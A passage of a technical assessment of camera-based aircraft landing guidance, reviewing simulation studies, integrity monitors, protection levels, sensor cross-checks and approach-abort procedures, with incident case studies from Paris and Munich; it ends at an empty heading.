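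The German BFU's *Investigation Report* gives timings for a similar incident in Munich in 2011. A Boeing 777 received irregular localizer signals for eight seconds as it descended from about 110 ft to 30 ft. The signal then drifted steadily, falsely showing the aircraft further and further to the right. The autopilot banked the aircraft up to 3.5° left, and the left main gear touched down six seconds after the drift began. Seven seconds later the aircraft left the 60 m wide runway.

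If the bank increased evenly over those six seconds, the aircraft had moved only about 4 m sideways by touchdown, but it was drifting at 1.8 m/s. The autopilot was still following the false signal and kept steering left on the ground. An assessor who looked only at the displacement at touchdown would have considered this landing much safer than it was. For errors that begin below about 100 ft, the sideways speed and bank angle at touchdown need checking too.

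### What the Michigan landing simulations tolerated

*Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System* (Shoouri, Jalili and colleagues, 2023) tested how much error a complete vision-guided approach could tolerate. The team, at the University of Michigan, built a landing system for a simulated Beechcraft Baron 58, a light twin-engine aircraft. A neural network finds the runway, other software locates its corners or painted markings, and PnP calculates the aircraft's position. The team then used falsification, an automated search for conditions that make a system break its specification. The search covered the last 800 m before the threshold in simulations without wind, which takes 16 seconds at the aircraft's target speed of 50 m/s.

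The specification applies until the aircraft is 5 m above the ground, where the flare begins.

| Quantity | Permitted range |
|---|---|
| Forward speed | from 5 knots below to 10 knots above 1.3 times the stall speed |
| Sideways speed | up to 1.5 m/s in either direction |
| Descent rate | from zero to twice the normal rate on a 3° path |
| Lateral position | within 2° of the centreline, measured from a point 3,048 m beyond the threshold |
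| Height | within 0.7° of the 3° path, with a further allowance of 305 m for the touchdown point |

The lateral position limit is so loose that an aircraft could meet the whole specification and still miss the runway. At the threshold, 2° from that distant point is 106 m, nearly five times the distance from the centreline to the edge of a 45 m runway. In practice, the aircraft broke the limits on sideways speed and descent rate, so the results mainly show when the controller had to correct too sharply.

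Shoouri and colleagues first gave the controller the true position and added errors to one quantity at a time. The controller tolerated lateral errors of up to 6.5 m and height errors of up to 16%, which is about 7.7 m at the start of the tested segment and 2.4 m at a height of 15 m. They tried only five samples for each limit, so a longer search might have found failures at smaller errors.

They then started the aircraft away from the correct path, by up to 10 m in each direction, and checked whether it could rejoin the path within the specification.

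| Position source | Lateral offsets tolerated | Vertical offsets tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| True position from the simulator | −6 to 7 m | −9 to 8 m |
| Vision estimator | −4 to 6 m | −7 to 6 m |

The vision estimator reduced each range by about a quarter, although its average error without an attack was only 0.28 m laterally and 0.69 m vertically. Some runs failed because the aircraft oscillated so severely that the runway left the camera's view. A moderate position error can therefore grow into a complete loss of guidance, which the first-order model does not capture.

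These starting offsets are real displacements, but a sudden false offset of the same size initially produces the same steering command. The study therefore suggests that this controller could cope with a sudden error of roughly 4 to 6 m in the last 16 seconds. A lasting 4 m error may still be unsafe, because the controller would smoothly follow the false path. The system's Kalman filter, which predicts where each runway point should appear next, ignores points that jump too far from their previous positions, so a large error in one image might have no effect, but the filter accepts a smaller one that persists.

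A heavier aircraft takes longer to correct its path. Kraïem, Cassaro and colleagues, in *A vision-based control solution for autonomous approach and landing of an airliner*, simulated a Boeing 747 that combined camera measurements with inertial data. In darker images, position errors reached nearly 2 m when the aircraft was far from the runway, and the aircraft, which is slow to move sideways, took longer to line up. It typically touched down within 3 m of the centreline. However, if the system lost the runway, the simulation switched to the aircraft's true position, so these results do not show how a lost detection would affect the landing.

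### Runway tracking on the ground

Researchers have studied closed-loop errors most thoroughly in TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers a taxiing aircraft along a centreline. Its neural network estimates the cross-track and heading errors from images taken by a wing-mounted camera. Boeing's main requirement is that the aircraft stay within 1.5 m of the centreline.

Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, simulated more than 4,000 runs of 30 seconds in varied light and weather. Because the aircraft could start up to 8 m off the centreline, they relaxed the requirement so that the aircraft had 10 seconds to come within 1.5 m of the centreline and then had to stay there. Only 55.2% of runs met this requirement, and in 9.1% the aircraft left the runway. When the researchers replaced the network's estimates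 with the true values in the failed runs, the system always met the requirement, so the network caused the failures. Retraining it on new images raised the success rate to as much as 86% and cut runway departures to 0.5%.

The system failed without being attacked. Some failures came from the aircraft's own shadow, which hardly moves in the image during a 30-second run, and others from a runway intersection that hid the markings. Both can affect many images in a row, so the false estimates can last long enough to steer the aircraft off course.

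In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues added a run-time guard to TaxiNet. The guard checks the network's internal values for patterns associated with large errors. If an image fails the check, the system takes another, and after a set number of consecutive failures it aborts. Of 11,108 test images, 82.1% passed. The average cross-track error was 1.07 m for those images and 1.185 m for all images, and the average heading error was 6.39° and 7.86° respectively. The guard also lowered the calculated probability of leaving the taxiway or turning too far, but the analysis used limits of 8 m and 35°, and the 8 m limit is much looser than Boeing's 1.5 m.

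Large mistakes remained common even with the guard. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) gives the position bands used to sort TaxiNet's estimates. When the aircraft was between 4.8 and 8 m left of the centreline, the network placed it within 1.6 m of the centre in 38% of all images and in 32% of those that passed the guard.

The calculation also assumes that each new image has the same 82.1% chance of passing, whether or not the previous one passed. Ten consecutive failures would then have a probability of about 3 in 100 million. A persistent shadow or attack would make failures cluster, so the system could abort far more often than calculated. If the persistent error does not trigger the guard, taking another image does not help.

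These results do not transfer directly to an approach. The taxiing aircraft in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) moves at 5 m/s and takes one image a second, so it travels 5 m between images. Our airliner travels 12 m between images even when it takes six a second. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) describes a taxiing aircraft with only two variables, cross-track position and heading, while Shoouri and colleagues needed twelve for a landing aircraft. A taxiing aircraft can also stop when its guidance becomes doubtful. The 1.5 m requirement therefore does not apply to approaches, although the TaxiNet studies show that ordinary visual conditions can cause lasting errors.

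### What an attack study has to report

To estimate how far an attack would move the aircraft, an assessor needs three things from the study:

- the number of consecutive images affected, with the image rate and any gaps between affected images;
- the direction and size of the error in each image, because errors to the left and right partly cancel while errors to one side accumulate;
- the distance from the runway at which the error begins and ends, which determines its size in metres and the time left to correct it.

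Allowing for how long an error lasts requires continuous image sequences. *PASS* lists these among the basic needs of navigation research and says integrity research also needs controllable errors and independently known true positions. It cautions that realistic-looking simulated images do not by themselves show that an error model applies to real approaches.

Many attack studies use separate still images, so they cannot measure how long an error lasts. The assessor can instead report two displacements, one for an error that lasts a single image and one for an error that lasts until touchdown. For a 10 m cross-track error with a T of 2 seconds, the range is 0.8 to 10 m. A range that wide usually includes both harmless and dangerous outcomes, so the study would have to be repeated on an image sequence to find out which applies.

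## Checking whether a navigation monitor would reject the error

Even a large, lasting error does no harm if the aircraft stops using the false position early enough. Suppose an attack adds 12 m to the height the vision system reports as our airliner passes 200 ft. That is two to three times the vertical accuracy required for Category I. At the 0.1 g assumed earlier, the autopilot moves the aircraft about half a metre in the first second. If a monitor withdraws the guidance within that second, the aircraft is still almost on its correct path. After the 6 seconds ICAO allows for a warning, it could have moved the full 12 m.

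A monitor can test whether the camera's own measurements agree with each other, or it can compare the camera's position with other sensors.

### From spare measurements to an alarm

Valentin and colleagues check runway corners with a form of RAIM, the test that satellite receivers use to find inconsistent signals. Joerger, Chan and Pervan (2014), in *Solution separation versus residual-based RAIM*, derived the mathematics for satellites. For a camera, the test has five steps:

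1. The network marks the four runway corners and estimates an uncertainty for each coordinate, which gives eight measurements.
2. PnP finds the position and orientation that fit these measurements best, which leaves two measurements spare.
3. The software calculates where the corners would appear from the fitted position. The differences between these points and the marked corners are the residuals.
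4. The software divides each residual by its uncertainty, then squares and adds the results. If only ordinary noise is present, the sum follows a known probability distribution, called chi-squared.
5. If the sum exceeds a threshold, the software raises an alarm and rejects the measurements.

The designer sets the threshold by choosing an acceptable false alarm rate. With two spare measurements, a threshold of 23 gives one false alarm in 100,000 images, or about one every four and a half hours at six images a second.

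That rate is correct only if the network estimates its uncertainty correctly. Valentin and colleagues found their network slightly overconfident and suggested increasing its predicted uncertainties by about 20%. If the true errors are 20% larger than predicted, the false alarm rate rises to about 1 in 3,000 images, or one every eight minutes. If the predicted uncertainties are too large, more real faults go undetected.

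Valentin and colleagues tried the test on a known fault by placing the far end of the runway 184 m too close in their validation images. The residuals were clearly larger than in the unaltered cases. As calculated earlier, the same mistake from 200 ft would change the computed height by less than 1 m. The test measures inconsistency, so it can reject a harmless error and accept a dangerous one that happens to fit the runway's shape.

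The calculation can also fail when the corners are right. *Integrity of Visual Navigation* (2022), a review of the field, explains that a position search starting from a poor first guess can settle on a wrong answer. The wrong answer's residuals can be nearly as small as the correct answer's.

### How a protection level is built

Passing the residual test does not rule out a fault, so the system also needs a protection level. For each direction, Bruvik and colleagues calculate it as

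protection level = k × σ + g × λ

The first term covers ordinary noise. σ is the standard deviation of the position error, and k is the number of standard deviations needed to make a larger error sufficiently unlikely.

The second term covers the worst fault that could go undetected. For each corner, the software finds the kind of misplacement that causes the most position error relative to the residual it leaves. The ratio of that error to the residual is g, and the software uses the largest g among the corners. λ is the fault size, measured by its residual, that the test would miss with exactly the permitted probability.

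That permitted probability depends on how often faults occur. Bruvik and colleagues allow a total risk of 1 in 100,000, split equally between noise and faults. They assume that each corner fails in 1 of 10,000 cases, so one of the four fails in about 4 of 10,000. Dividing the faults' share of the risk by this rate gives 1.25%. The test is allowed to miss a fault of size λ about once in 80 times because such faults are assumed to be rare.

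Designers have to limit the margin they add to this bound, because if the bound exceeds the alert limit, the system counts as unavailable even when its position is correct. *Integrity of Visual Navigation* notes that frequent false alerts interrupt the guidance.

### Bounds for a simulated runway

In August 2026, Bruvik and colleagues calculated protection levels for a simulated runway 50 m wide and 3 km long, seen through the 25 mm camera described earlier. They used the four corners as keypoints and added random noise with a standard deviation of one pixel to each coordinate.

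At 2 km from the threshold, our airliner is about 390 ft above the runway. If other sensors supply the orientation, the bounds there are about 2.5 m cross-track, 6 m vertically and just under 140 m along-track. In a linear approximation of the same case, noise accounts for a little under half of the vertical bound and a possible undetected fault accounts for the rest.

If the camera also has to estimate orientation, the along-track bound exceeds 700 m and the cross-track and vertical bounds are 24 to 52 m. Even 24 m is more than twice the usual Category I vertical alert limit of 10 m, so the system would be unavailable. The bounds for estimating position alone are within both that limit and the 40 m lateral limit.

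These results do not yet meet the aviation requirement, because the study allows a risk of 1 in 100,000 for a single position estimate, whereas ICAO allows 2 in 10 million for a whole approach. Repeating the position-only calculation with ICAO's figure raises the bounds by just under a fifth, to about 3.0 m cross-track and 7.1 m vertically. The bounds are still within the limits, provided the risk does not build up from one image to the next.

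More noise or a small orientation error could eliminate the remaining vertical margin of about 3 m. Protection levels grow in proportion to the noise, so the vertical bound would reach 10 m at about 1.4 pixels of noise. The calculation also treats the orientation from other sensors as exact. At 2 km, a pitch error of 0.05° adds about 4 m of vertical error, which the residual test would usually not detect.

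The assumed fault rate is a bigger uncertainty, because Bruvik and colleagues had no fault statistics for such networks. *PASS* can generate some of the missing fault cases by simulating wrong runway coordinates, a badly calibrated camera or birds in front of the runway.

The fault rate matters because a monitor that covers one faulty corner at a time does not protect against two failing together. At the assumed rate, the chance of a double fault is about 6 in 100 million, nearly a third of the Category I allowance. If each corner failed in 1.8 of 10,000 cases, double faults would use up the whole allowance, and the system could not provide a valid protection level.

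An aircraft without a crew would have an even smaller allowance. According to the study in Inside GNSS, the Category I allowance includes a factor of seven for the crew's ability to limit the consequences of false guidance. Without that factor, the allowance falls from 2 in 10 million to about 3 in 100 million, which is less than the chance of a double fault at the assumed rate.

More keypoints would tighten the bounds. In simulation, from 1 km away and 150 m up, the along-track bound for full-pose estimation fell from over 400 m with four keypoints to about 32 m with 20 and below 26 m with 30. The cross-track and vertical bounds shrank at a similar rate. In theory, doubling the number of keypoints reduces the noise term by 29% and the fault term by 41%. A fifth keypoint also makes it possible to cover two simultaneous faults. However, the extra points in the simulation lay along the runway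 edges, and a shadow or worn paint could shift several points on a real edge together.

### When the fault is deliberate

Bruvik and colleagues assume that faults are rare, that keypoints fail independently, and that only one fails at a time when there are four corners. A deliberate disturbance may violate any of these assumptions.

The least serious problem is that faults are no longer rare. Suppose one corner is certain to be faulty, and the designer still wants undetected errors beyond the bound to occur no more than 2 times in 10 million. The test must then miss far less than the 1.25% of faults allowed above. For the position-only case at 2 km, this raises the vertical bound from about 6 m to about 8 m, which is still below the alert limit. A well-designed monitor can therefore protect against a disturbance to a single corner, even a deliberate one.

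A disturbance that affects several corners is much harder to guard against. With six unknowns, three sound corners provide just enough information to calculate the position and expose a fault in the fourth, but two do not. *RAIM and Failure Mode Slope* (Uwineza and Farrell, 2023) explains that, in general, once there are more faulty measurements than spare ones, some faults leave no residual and the possible error has no upper bound. Getting the orientation from another sensor increases the number of spare measurements from two to five, which makes the test stronger but does not remove this limit.

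It is also doubtful that the corner errors are independent. Uwineza and Farrell note that early satellite monitors assumed only one fault at a time, because two satellites were unlikely to fail at the same moment. A spoofer breaks that assumption by altering all the satellite measurements in an area together. Runway corners have even more in common than satellites do, since one network finds all of them in the same image. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that their test weakens as the corner errors become more correlated and detects nothing if they are perfectly correlated.

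Shared errors also occur without an attacker. *Integrity of Visual Navigation* reports that software for finding image features often misplaces a large portion of them, sometimes more than half. If most measurements share an error, a simple rule that rejects the minority will throw away the good ones.

The monitor may still reject an attacked image, because many disturbances probably leave the corners in positions that don't fit the runway. But the guarantee doesn't cover these disturbances, so an assessor needs evidence from the attack itself. If the researchers ran the residual test on the attacked images and reported how many it rejected, the assessor can use that figure. Otherwise, it is safer to assume that the test gives no protection.

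### Monitors that examine the image or the network

Other monitors look for signs that the network is likely to be wrong. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested three of them on 2,212 synthetic runway images:

- a position check, which uses other sensors to confirm that the aircraft is in the region where the system should work;
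- an image check, which looks for unusual brightness, colour saturation, detail or edges;
- a network check, which compares the network's internal values with those from correct detections.

The runway detector made an error in 20.2% of the images. The team counted any predicted box with an IoU below 0.7 as wrong, so some of these errors might be small enough in metres to be harmless.

| Monitor | Errors rejected (% of all images) | Correct results rejected (% of all images) |
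|---|---|---|
| Position check | 4.6 | 15.9 |
| Image check | 4.1 | 15.0 |
| Network check | 4.0 | 6.6 |
| All three | 9.7 | 31.1 |

Together, the monitors caught about half of the errors but needlessly rejected nearly a third of all images. Dario and colleagues conclude that such systems would be unavailable too often for safety-critical use. The rate of needless rejections would probably be lower on a normal approach, because the position check rejects only images taken outside the intended approach region. In unusual light, the image and network checks could still reject many images in a row, leaving the filter without new positions.

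The team also added blur, fog, noise and excess brightness to the images. At the highest levels of brightness, defocus blur and noise, the image check rejected every image. The network check did much worse, catching only about 6% of the errors under the strongest noise. Dario and colleagues attribute this to the check relying on the same network that the noise disturbs.

The team lists adversarial attacks among the threats that a network check should catch, but did not include any in its experiments. These attacks are inputs altered to mislead a network while looking normal to people. The image check is less likely to help against an alteration too subtle to change the picture's overall brightness or detail. The position check cannot detect altered images because it never compares the camera's result with the aircraft's known position.

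### Comparing the camera with other sensors

Comparing the camera's position estimate directly with readings from a radio altimeter or a satellite receiver avoids many of these problems, because a disturbance that causes an error in the camera's estimate does not normally affect those sensors. However, each sensor can check only part of the estimate.

| Sensor | What it can check | How quickly | Main weakness | If satellite signals are jammed |
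|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inertial reference | orientation and sudden changes in position | within one image | its own position drifts | works, but its drift goes uncorrected |
| Radio altimeter | height above the ground | almost immediately | uneven ground, no cross-track check | works |
| Satellite receiver | position in all directions | about one second | its own errors of several metres | lost |
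| ILS | cross-track and vertical deviation | almost immediately | needs equipment at the airport | works |

An inertial reference measures acceleration and rotation many times a second. If the position estimated from the camera jumps 10 m sideways between two images, the aircraft would have needed to accelerate at more than 70 g to move that far, so the jump must be false. The inertial reference is less useful for confirming a steady position because its own position estimate drifts. Assuming a speed error of 0.5 m/s, it drifts 6 m in the 12 seconds from 200 ft to the threshold and 32 m in the 65 seconds from 1,000 ft to 200 ft.

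The comparison also has to use an inertial position that the camera has not corrected. If a filter blends the camera and inertial positions, a lasting camera error gradually shifts the blended position toward the camera's, and the disagreement between them disappears.

A radio altimeter can quickly check height, the direction with the tightest limits. It can also expose some distance errors. In the earlier example of a runway that looks too wide, the camera's height estimate is 6.1 m too low at 200 ft, which would stand out over level ground. Over slopes, the software needs a stored terrain profile for this comparison.

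A satellite position covers every direction, but the comparison can be no more precise than that position. In EASA's model, the standard deviation of the vertical error can reach 1.7 m before the system counts as unavailable. At that limit, if the monitor compares the satellite position with the camera's height estimate at 200 ft and allows one false alarm in 100,000 comparisons, it must ignore differences of up to 7.7 m. It would detect a 10 m camera error about 90% of the time but a 5 m error only 6% of the time. If the standard deviation were half as large, it would detect the 5 m error 88% of the time. Repeating the comparison every second adds little, because satellite errors change slowly.

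ILS provides another check on the two axes that matter most, without using the camera or the satellites. However, the study in Inside GNSS reports that authorities are gradually reducing conventional radio aids to a minimum network, which makes ILS availability a problem. The airports where a camera would be most useful are also the least likely to have an ILS.

If the monitor has only two sources and they disagree, it can raise an alarm but cannot identify which one is wrong. In Sydney, Chicago and Munich, the ILS signal was faulty, and a camera might have been right. A third source lets the system identify the one that disagrees with the other two, provided that all three are independent.

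Camera and satellite navigation often aren't fully independent. *Vision-Aided RAIM* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) treats landmarks in camera images as additional satellites to help a receiver check its GPS position during landing. With this design, an attack on the camera might make the receiver reject good satellite signals. The study in Inside GNSS suggests the reverse, using a position from another source to narrow the search for the runway in the image. If that position comes from satellites and is wrong, the vision system may search the wrong part of the image.

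### What jamming removes

The study in Inside GNSS proposes keeping two separate navigation solutions. The main one combines satellite, inertial and barometric measurements, and the other uses camera measurements in place of the satellite ones. The aircraft follows the main solution until the satellite service is declared unavailable, then switches to the camera solution.

In this design, an attack on the camera does not affect the guidance while satellite positioning works. Jamming the satellite signals both removes the only check that covers all three directions and makes the camera the main source of position. The system does not indicate which solution is in use, so the crew may not know that the check is gone. Under current rules for satellite approaches, a loss of the satellite service triggers an alert and the pilot must abandon the approach. The proposed design gives up that protection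 to reduce the number of interrupted approaches.

At an airport without an ILS, the remaining checks detect vertical errors much better than lateral ones. The radio altimeter can still reveal a height error of several metres over level ground. Only the inertial position can check for a steady cross-track error, and it drifts once jamming blocks the satellite signals. If jamming began at 200 ft, the drift would be 6 m at the threshold, which would still allow a rough check. If it began at 1,000 ft, the drift would reach 32 m by 200 ft and hide a 10 m camera error.

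Spoofing can be worse than jamming because the receiver keeps supplying a position. *C/N0 Analysis-Based GPS Spoofing Detection with Variable Antenna Orientations* (2025) warns that false satellite positions can build up errors in the inertial reference and leave the navigation software with conflicting information from ground aids. For an attack on both the camera and the satellite signals, the inertial reference should therefore count as an independent check only if it runs without satellite corrections.

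## Checking whether the approach would be broken off

If no monitor rejects a false position, the aircraft follows it until a pilot or an automatic system breaks off the approach. The pilot or system has to notice that the aircraft is in the wrong place early enough for a go-around to work.

How early the deviation must be detectable depends on how far the aircraft sinks before it starts to climb. EASA allows a deviation alert one second to operate, and in some of its obstacle calculations it assumes that the crew needs another second to start the go-around after noticing the problem. Our airliner sinks about 25 ft in those two seconds and loses more height before it stops descending. An Airbus A320 that nearly hit the ground near Paris in 2022 gives a rough figure for that further loss. The captain pulled the nose up almost as hard as the controls allowed at 52 ft, and the aircraft sank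 another 46 ft, to 6 ft, before it climbed.

Together, the two amounts suggest that a deviation must become noticeable above about 70 ft for the wheels to stay off the ground. This estimate comes from a single event, and other aircraft will differ. EASA requires Category III aircraft to be able to go around safely from any point down to touchdown, even if the wheels briefly touch the runway, but this helps only if the aircraft is over the runway.

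### Decision heights and visual references

EASA sets two conditions for continuing below the decision height. The pilot must have adequate visual references and must have judged by eye that the aircraft's position and path are good enough to continue. The second condition matters more under attack, because a pilot can see the approach lights even when the aircraft is badly lined up.

Visibility limits use the runway visual range (RVR), which is how far a pilot on the runway centreline can see the runway's markings or lights. The limits below come from a 1998 German guideline quoted by the BFU. EASA's certification rules use the same height bands without the letters and leave the visibility limits to national authorities. The last column applies to our airliner at the lowest decision height in each band.

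| Category | Decision height | Lowest RVR | Time left to the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 200 ft or more | 550 m | 12 s |
| II | 100 ft to just under 200 ft | 300 m | 4 s |
| IIIa | 50 ft to just under 100 ft | 200 m | none |
| IIIb | under 50 ft, or none | 75 m | none |
| IIIc | none | none | none |

European operating rules specify what the pilot has to see. For Category I, one recognisable feature is enough, such as part of the approach lights, the threshold or the runway edge lights. For Category II, the pilot needs to see at least three consecutive lights and a feature that lies across the path, such as an approach-light crossbar, which shows whether the wings are level. Category III with a decision height of 50 ft or more also requires three consecutive lights. With a lower decision height, a single centreline light can be enough.

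In the worst permitted visibility, a pilot can learn very little from these references. At 200 ft our airliner is 870 m from the threshold, so a pilot who can see 550 m sees approach lights but no runway. At 100 ft, with an RVR of 300 m, the threshold is only just coming into view.

The lights still reveal a sideways error fairly well. From an aircraft on the centreline, the central row of approach lights appears to run straight up towards the horizon. From one side, the row appears to lean by an angle whose tangent is the sideways offset divided by the height. A 10 m offset makes it lean by about 2° at 1,000 ft, 9° at 200 ft and 18° at 100 ft. A pilot could easily miss a 2° lean but would probably notice one of 18°.

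Height errors are harder to judge from the lights alone. Many runways have a precision approach path indicator (PAPI), four lamps that change from white to red at slightly different angles. Two white and two red mean the aircraft is on the correct path. With the usual settings for a 3° path, the pilot of an aircraft 10 m low at 1,000 ft still sees two of each. Where the aircraft should be at 200 ft, a pilot who is 10 m low sees three red lights and is close to seeing four. Under the German guideline, the PAPI is switched off during Category II operations, so the pilot loses this cue in the worst weather.

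### Alert height

Some Category III operations have no decision height, and the pilot does not have to see anything before landing. These operations depend on a fail-operational landing system, which can complete the approach, flare and landing after one failure. The system typically has three autopilots that compare their outputs, or two that each have their own monitor.

These operations use an alert height, which EASA sets at no less than 100 ft and normally no more than 300 ft. If one of the required duplicate systems fails above the alert height, the crew goes around or changes to an approach with a higher decision height. If one fails below the alert height, the crew ignores the failure and lets the remaining systems land the aircraft.

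A decision height is a check on whether the aircraft is in the right place, while an alert height is only a check on whether the equipment is working. An attack that gives every autopilot the same false position does not look like an equipment failure, so the approach continues past the alert height as normal.

EASA also lets manufacturers suppress some failure warnings below the alert height, but only if the automatic landing can continue and the crew doesn't need to act. A warning that the position from the camera is unreliable could not be suppressed if the camera were the sole source of guidance, because the landing could not safely continue.

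### Stabilised-approach criteria

Airlines also require the aircraft to settle into a steady descent well before the decision height. If the descent is not steady by a set height, often called a gate, or becomes unsteady later, the crew should go around. The best-known criteria are the Flight Safety Foundation's from 2000. *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017) reprints them for reference.

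| Item | Flight Safety Foundation criterion |
|---|---|
| Gate | 1,000 ft above the airport in cloud or poor visibility, 500 ft in clear weather |
| Speed | between the reference landing speed and 20 knots above it |
| Sink rate | no more than 1,000 ft a minute |
| ILS deviation | within one dot of the localizer and the glide slope |
| Aircraft | set up for landing, with suitable power and only small changes of heading and pitch |

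For Category II and III approaches, the aircraft must stay within a narrower band on a magnified localizer scale. FAA guidance to airlines uses the same two gates and the same sink rate but describes the path in words, as one the pilot should be able to hold with only normal corrections. European rules define a stabilised approach by the aircraft's configuration, energy and control of its path, and leave most numbers to the airline.

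An aircraft can meet the requirements for speed, sink rate, power and configuration while descending steadily towards the wrong place, because none of them depends on its position. Only the ILS deviation shows where the aircraft is, and its tolerance in metres varies a great deal.

### What one dot means in metres

The table uses a two-dot display and the same 3,000 m runway and 3° path as before. The last two columns show how far the needle would move if an ILS independent of the camera measured a 10 m error.

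| Height | One dot, lateral | One dot, vertical | 10 m lateral error | 10 m vertical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ft | 143 m | 37 m | 0.07 dots | 0.3 dots |
| 200 ft | 68 m | 7.3 m | 0.15 dots | 1.4 dots |
| 100 ft | 58 m | 3.7 m | 0.17 dots | 2.7 dots |

At 200 ft, an aircraft one dot to the side is three times as far from the centreline as the edge of a 45 m runway. Even over the threshold, one dot is 53 m, while the landing limits allow the outboard wheels no more than 21 m from the centreline. The one-dot criterion therefore doesn't protect the landing from a sideways error on its own, and works because the pilot normally keeps reducing the deviation and then looks out of the window.

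The same criterion is strict vertically. One dot at 200 ft is less than the 10 m Category I alert limit, and one dot at 100 ft is close to the strict 4 m accuracy requirement. A crew that follows the camera but also monitors independent ILS needles would have a good chance of noticing a 10 m height error by 200 ft, but would probably not notice a 10 m sideways error, because the needle would move by about a seventh of a dot.

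These conversions apply to angular displays that imitate an ILS. A designer could instead scale a camera system's display in fixed metres, and an assessor would then have to find out how many metres one dot represents.

### Automatic deviation alerts

For Category II and III, EASA also requires an automatic excess-deviation alert at each pilot's station. The standard settings are the Category II tracking limits given earlier, which are one dot (75 µA) for the glide path and a third of a dot (25 µA) for the localizer. The localizer setting still allows a lateral deviation of 19 m at 100 ft.

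The Category II alert must be active at least from 300 ft down to the decision height, and must operate within one second of the aircraft passing the limit. The glide path alert should not operate below 100 ft. The alert may fail when needed on at most one approach in 1,000.

If the alert used a source that the attack did not affect, it would catch most dangerous height errors between 300 and 100 ft but miss many dangerous sideways errors. A constant sideways error of 15 m would not trigger it at any height on the approach, although an aircraft that barely meets the touchdown requirement can tolerate only about 2 m.

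### Centred needles on a false path

All these checks fail if the position estimated from the camera also drives the deviation display, because the needles and the automatic alert then respond only to the flying error. With an accurate autopilot, the needles stay centred while the aircraft follows the false path, and the approach can look better than a normal one flown by hand.

The sink rate is not much help either. If the false path gradually becomes steeper than the correct one, our airliner, which normally descends at 740 ft a minute, can descend 260 ft a minute (1.3 m a second) faster before it reaches the Foundation's limit. That adds up to 13 m of height error in ten seconds. If the false path is parallel to the correct one, the sink rate is normal once the aircraft has settled on it.

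EASA recognises the same problem with satellite guidance. In its Category III rules, it warns that the crew may be unable to observe the effect of an undetected satellite error.

Duplicate equipment does not help if every unit depends on the same false information. For Category III, EASA requires two receivers, and each pilot's display must take its deviations from a source independent of the other pilot's. This protects against a faulty receiver but not a faulty signal. Likewise, two cameras pointed at the same altered runway markings may produce the same error.

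Detection then depends on a source the attack does not affect, or on what the pilot can see outside. The following three incidents did not involve cameras or attackers, but each tested at least one of these defences.

### A height error in cloud near Paris

In May 2022, an Airbus A320 was approaching Paris Charles de Gaulle on a procedure that used satellites for lateral guidance and a barometric altimeter for vertical guidance. BEA's *Serious incident to the AIRBUS A320 registered 9H-EMU* (2024), a French government investigation, found that a controller had given the crew an air pressure setting 10 hPa too high. The altimeters therefore read about 280 ft (85 m) too high, and the aircraft flew parallel to the correct path but that far below it.

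The crew had no sign of this in the cockpit. At the airline's 1,000 ft gate, the aircraft was set up for landing, at its target speed, and descending at 738 ft a minute. The captain said that the co-pilot had compared altitude with distance at every nautical mile and found the aircraft on the slope each time. The comparison could not reveal the error, because the altitude came from the same altimeters that had put the aircraft on the wrong path.

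The last seconds show how little margin remained:

| Time | Height above the ground | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 11:41:32 | 239 ft | a low-altitude warning operates in the control tower |
| 11:41:41 | 122 ft | the altimeters show roughly the decision altitude, and the controller begins to warn the crew |
| 11:41:47 | 52 ft | the autopilot disengages and the captain pulls the nose up |
| 11:41:50 | 6 ft | the aircraft reaches its lowest point, 0.9 nautical miles before the runway |

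The crew said they had not heard the controller's warning. They went around because they had reached their decision altitude without seeing the runway or its lights, which the controllers had forgotten to switch on. At its earlier rate of descent, the aircraft would have covered the last 6 ft in half a second. Following the rule about visual references saved the aircraft, even though nobody on board knew about the error.

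The A320's radio altimeter correctly showed 837 ft when the crew believed they were 1,000 ft above the airport. BEA's *Final report summary* (2024) explains that neither the aircraft's instruments nor the controllers' tools were designed to detect a wrong pressure setting. The ground proximity system worked as designed but gave no warning. An independent sensor therefore counts as a defence only if software or a crew procedure compares its reading with the guidance.

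The crew then flew a second approach with the same wrong setting. This time the approach lights were on, and they saw the ground from more than 600 ft. The captain remembered seeing two or perhaps three red PAPI lights. He disconnected the autopilot, corrected the path by eye and landed normally. He learned that something had been wrong only when the airline's chief pilot called two days later.

In clear weather, a pilot might correct the effect of a camera attack without realising that the system had failed, and the next crew would receive no warning. A lack of reported incidents would therefore be weak evidence that a landing camera had never given a dangerously wrong position.

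A barometric check is also coarse. In this case, an error of 10 hPa changed the indicated height by 85 m, or about 8.5 m per hectopascal. Controllers usually give the altimeter setting in whole hectopascals, and rounding alone can cause an error of about 4 m. A barometric altimeter would have exposed an 85 m camera error but could easily miss one of 10 m.

### A late sideways error at Munich

The Boeing 777 that left the runway at Munich in 2011 landed in much better visibility, 2,000 m with a cloud base of about 300 ft, so the pilots should have been able to see the runway for most of the last 300 ft. But the disturbance to the localizer signal did not begin until about 110 ft.

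According to the BFU, the 777's three localizer receivers all received the same disturbed signal, so the aircraft detected no disagreement between them. The ground monitors did not register a fault either, because the disturbance was too short. The crew noticed only at about 30 ft, when the aircraft banked and began to drift.

The captain then pressed the go-around switches, but the left wheels touched the ground at almost the same moment. On this aircraft, touchdown disables the automatic go-around mode if the crew has not already engaged it. The captain had expected an automatic go-around and did not disconnect the autopilot, which kept steering left. Both pilots pushed the right rudder pedal, but the autopilot disengaged only after the aircraft had left the runway.

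The crew therefore detected the error and chose the right response, but a second or two too late. FlightGlobal reports that the same design feature affected an Emirates 777 at Dubai in 2016, when the crew tried to go around after touching down. For an error that begins below 100 ft, an assessor should check when the aircraft's go-around mode becomes unavailable.

The accident happened even though the airline's manuals warned that the signal could be disturbed in this weather and told pilots to guard the controls during an automatic landing. The crew did not tell the controllers that the landing would be automatic. If they had, the controllers would have kept the departing aircraft on the ground until the 777 had landed.

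### The wrong surface at San Francisco

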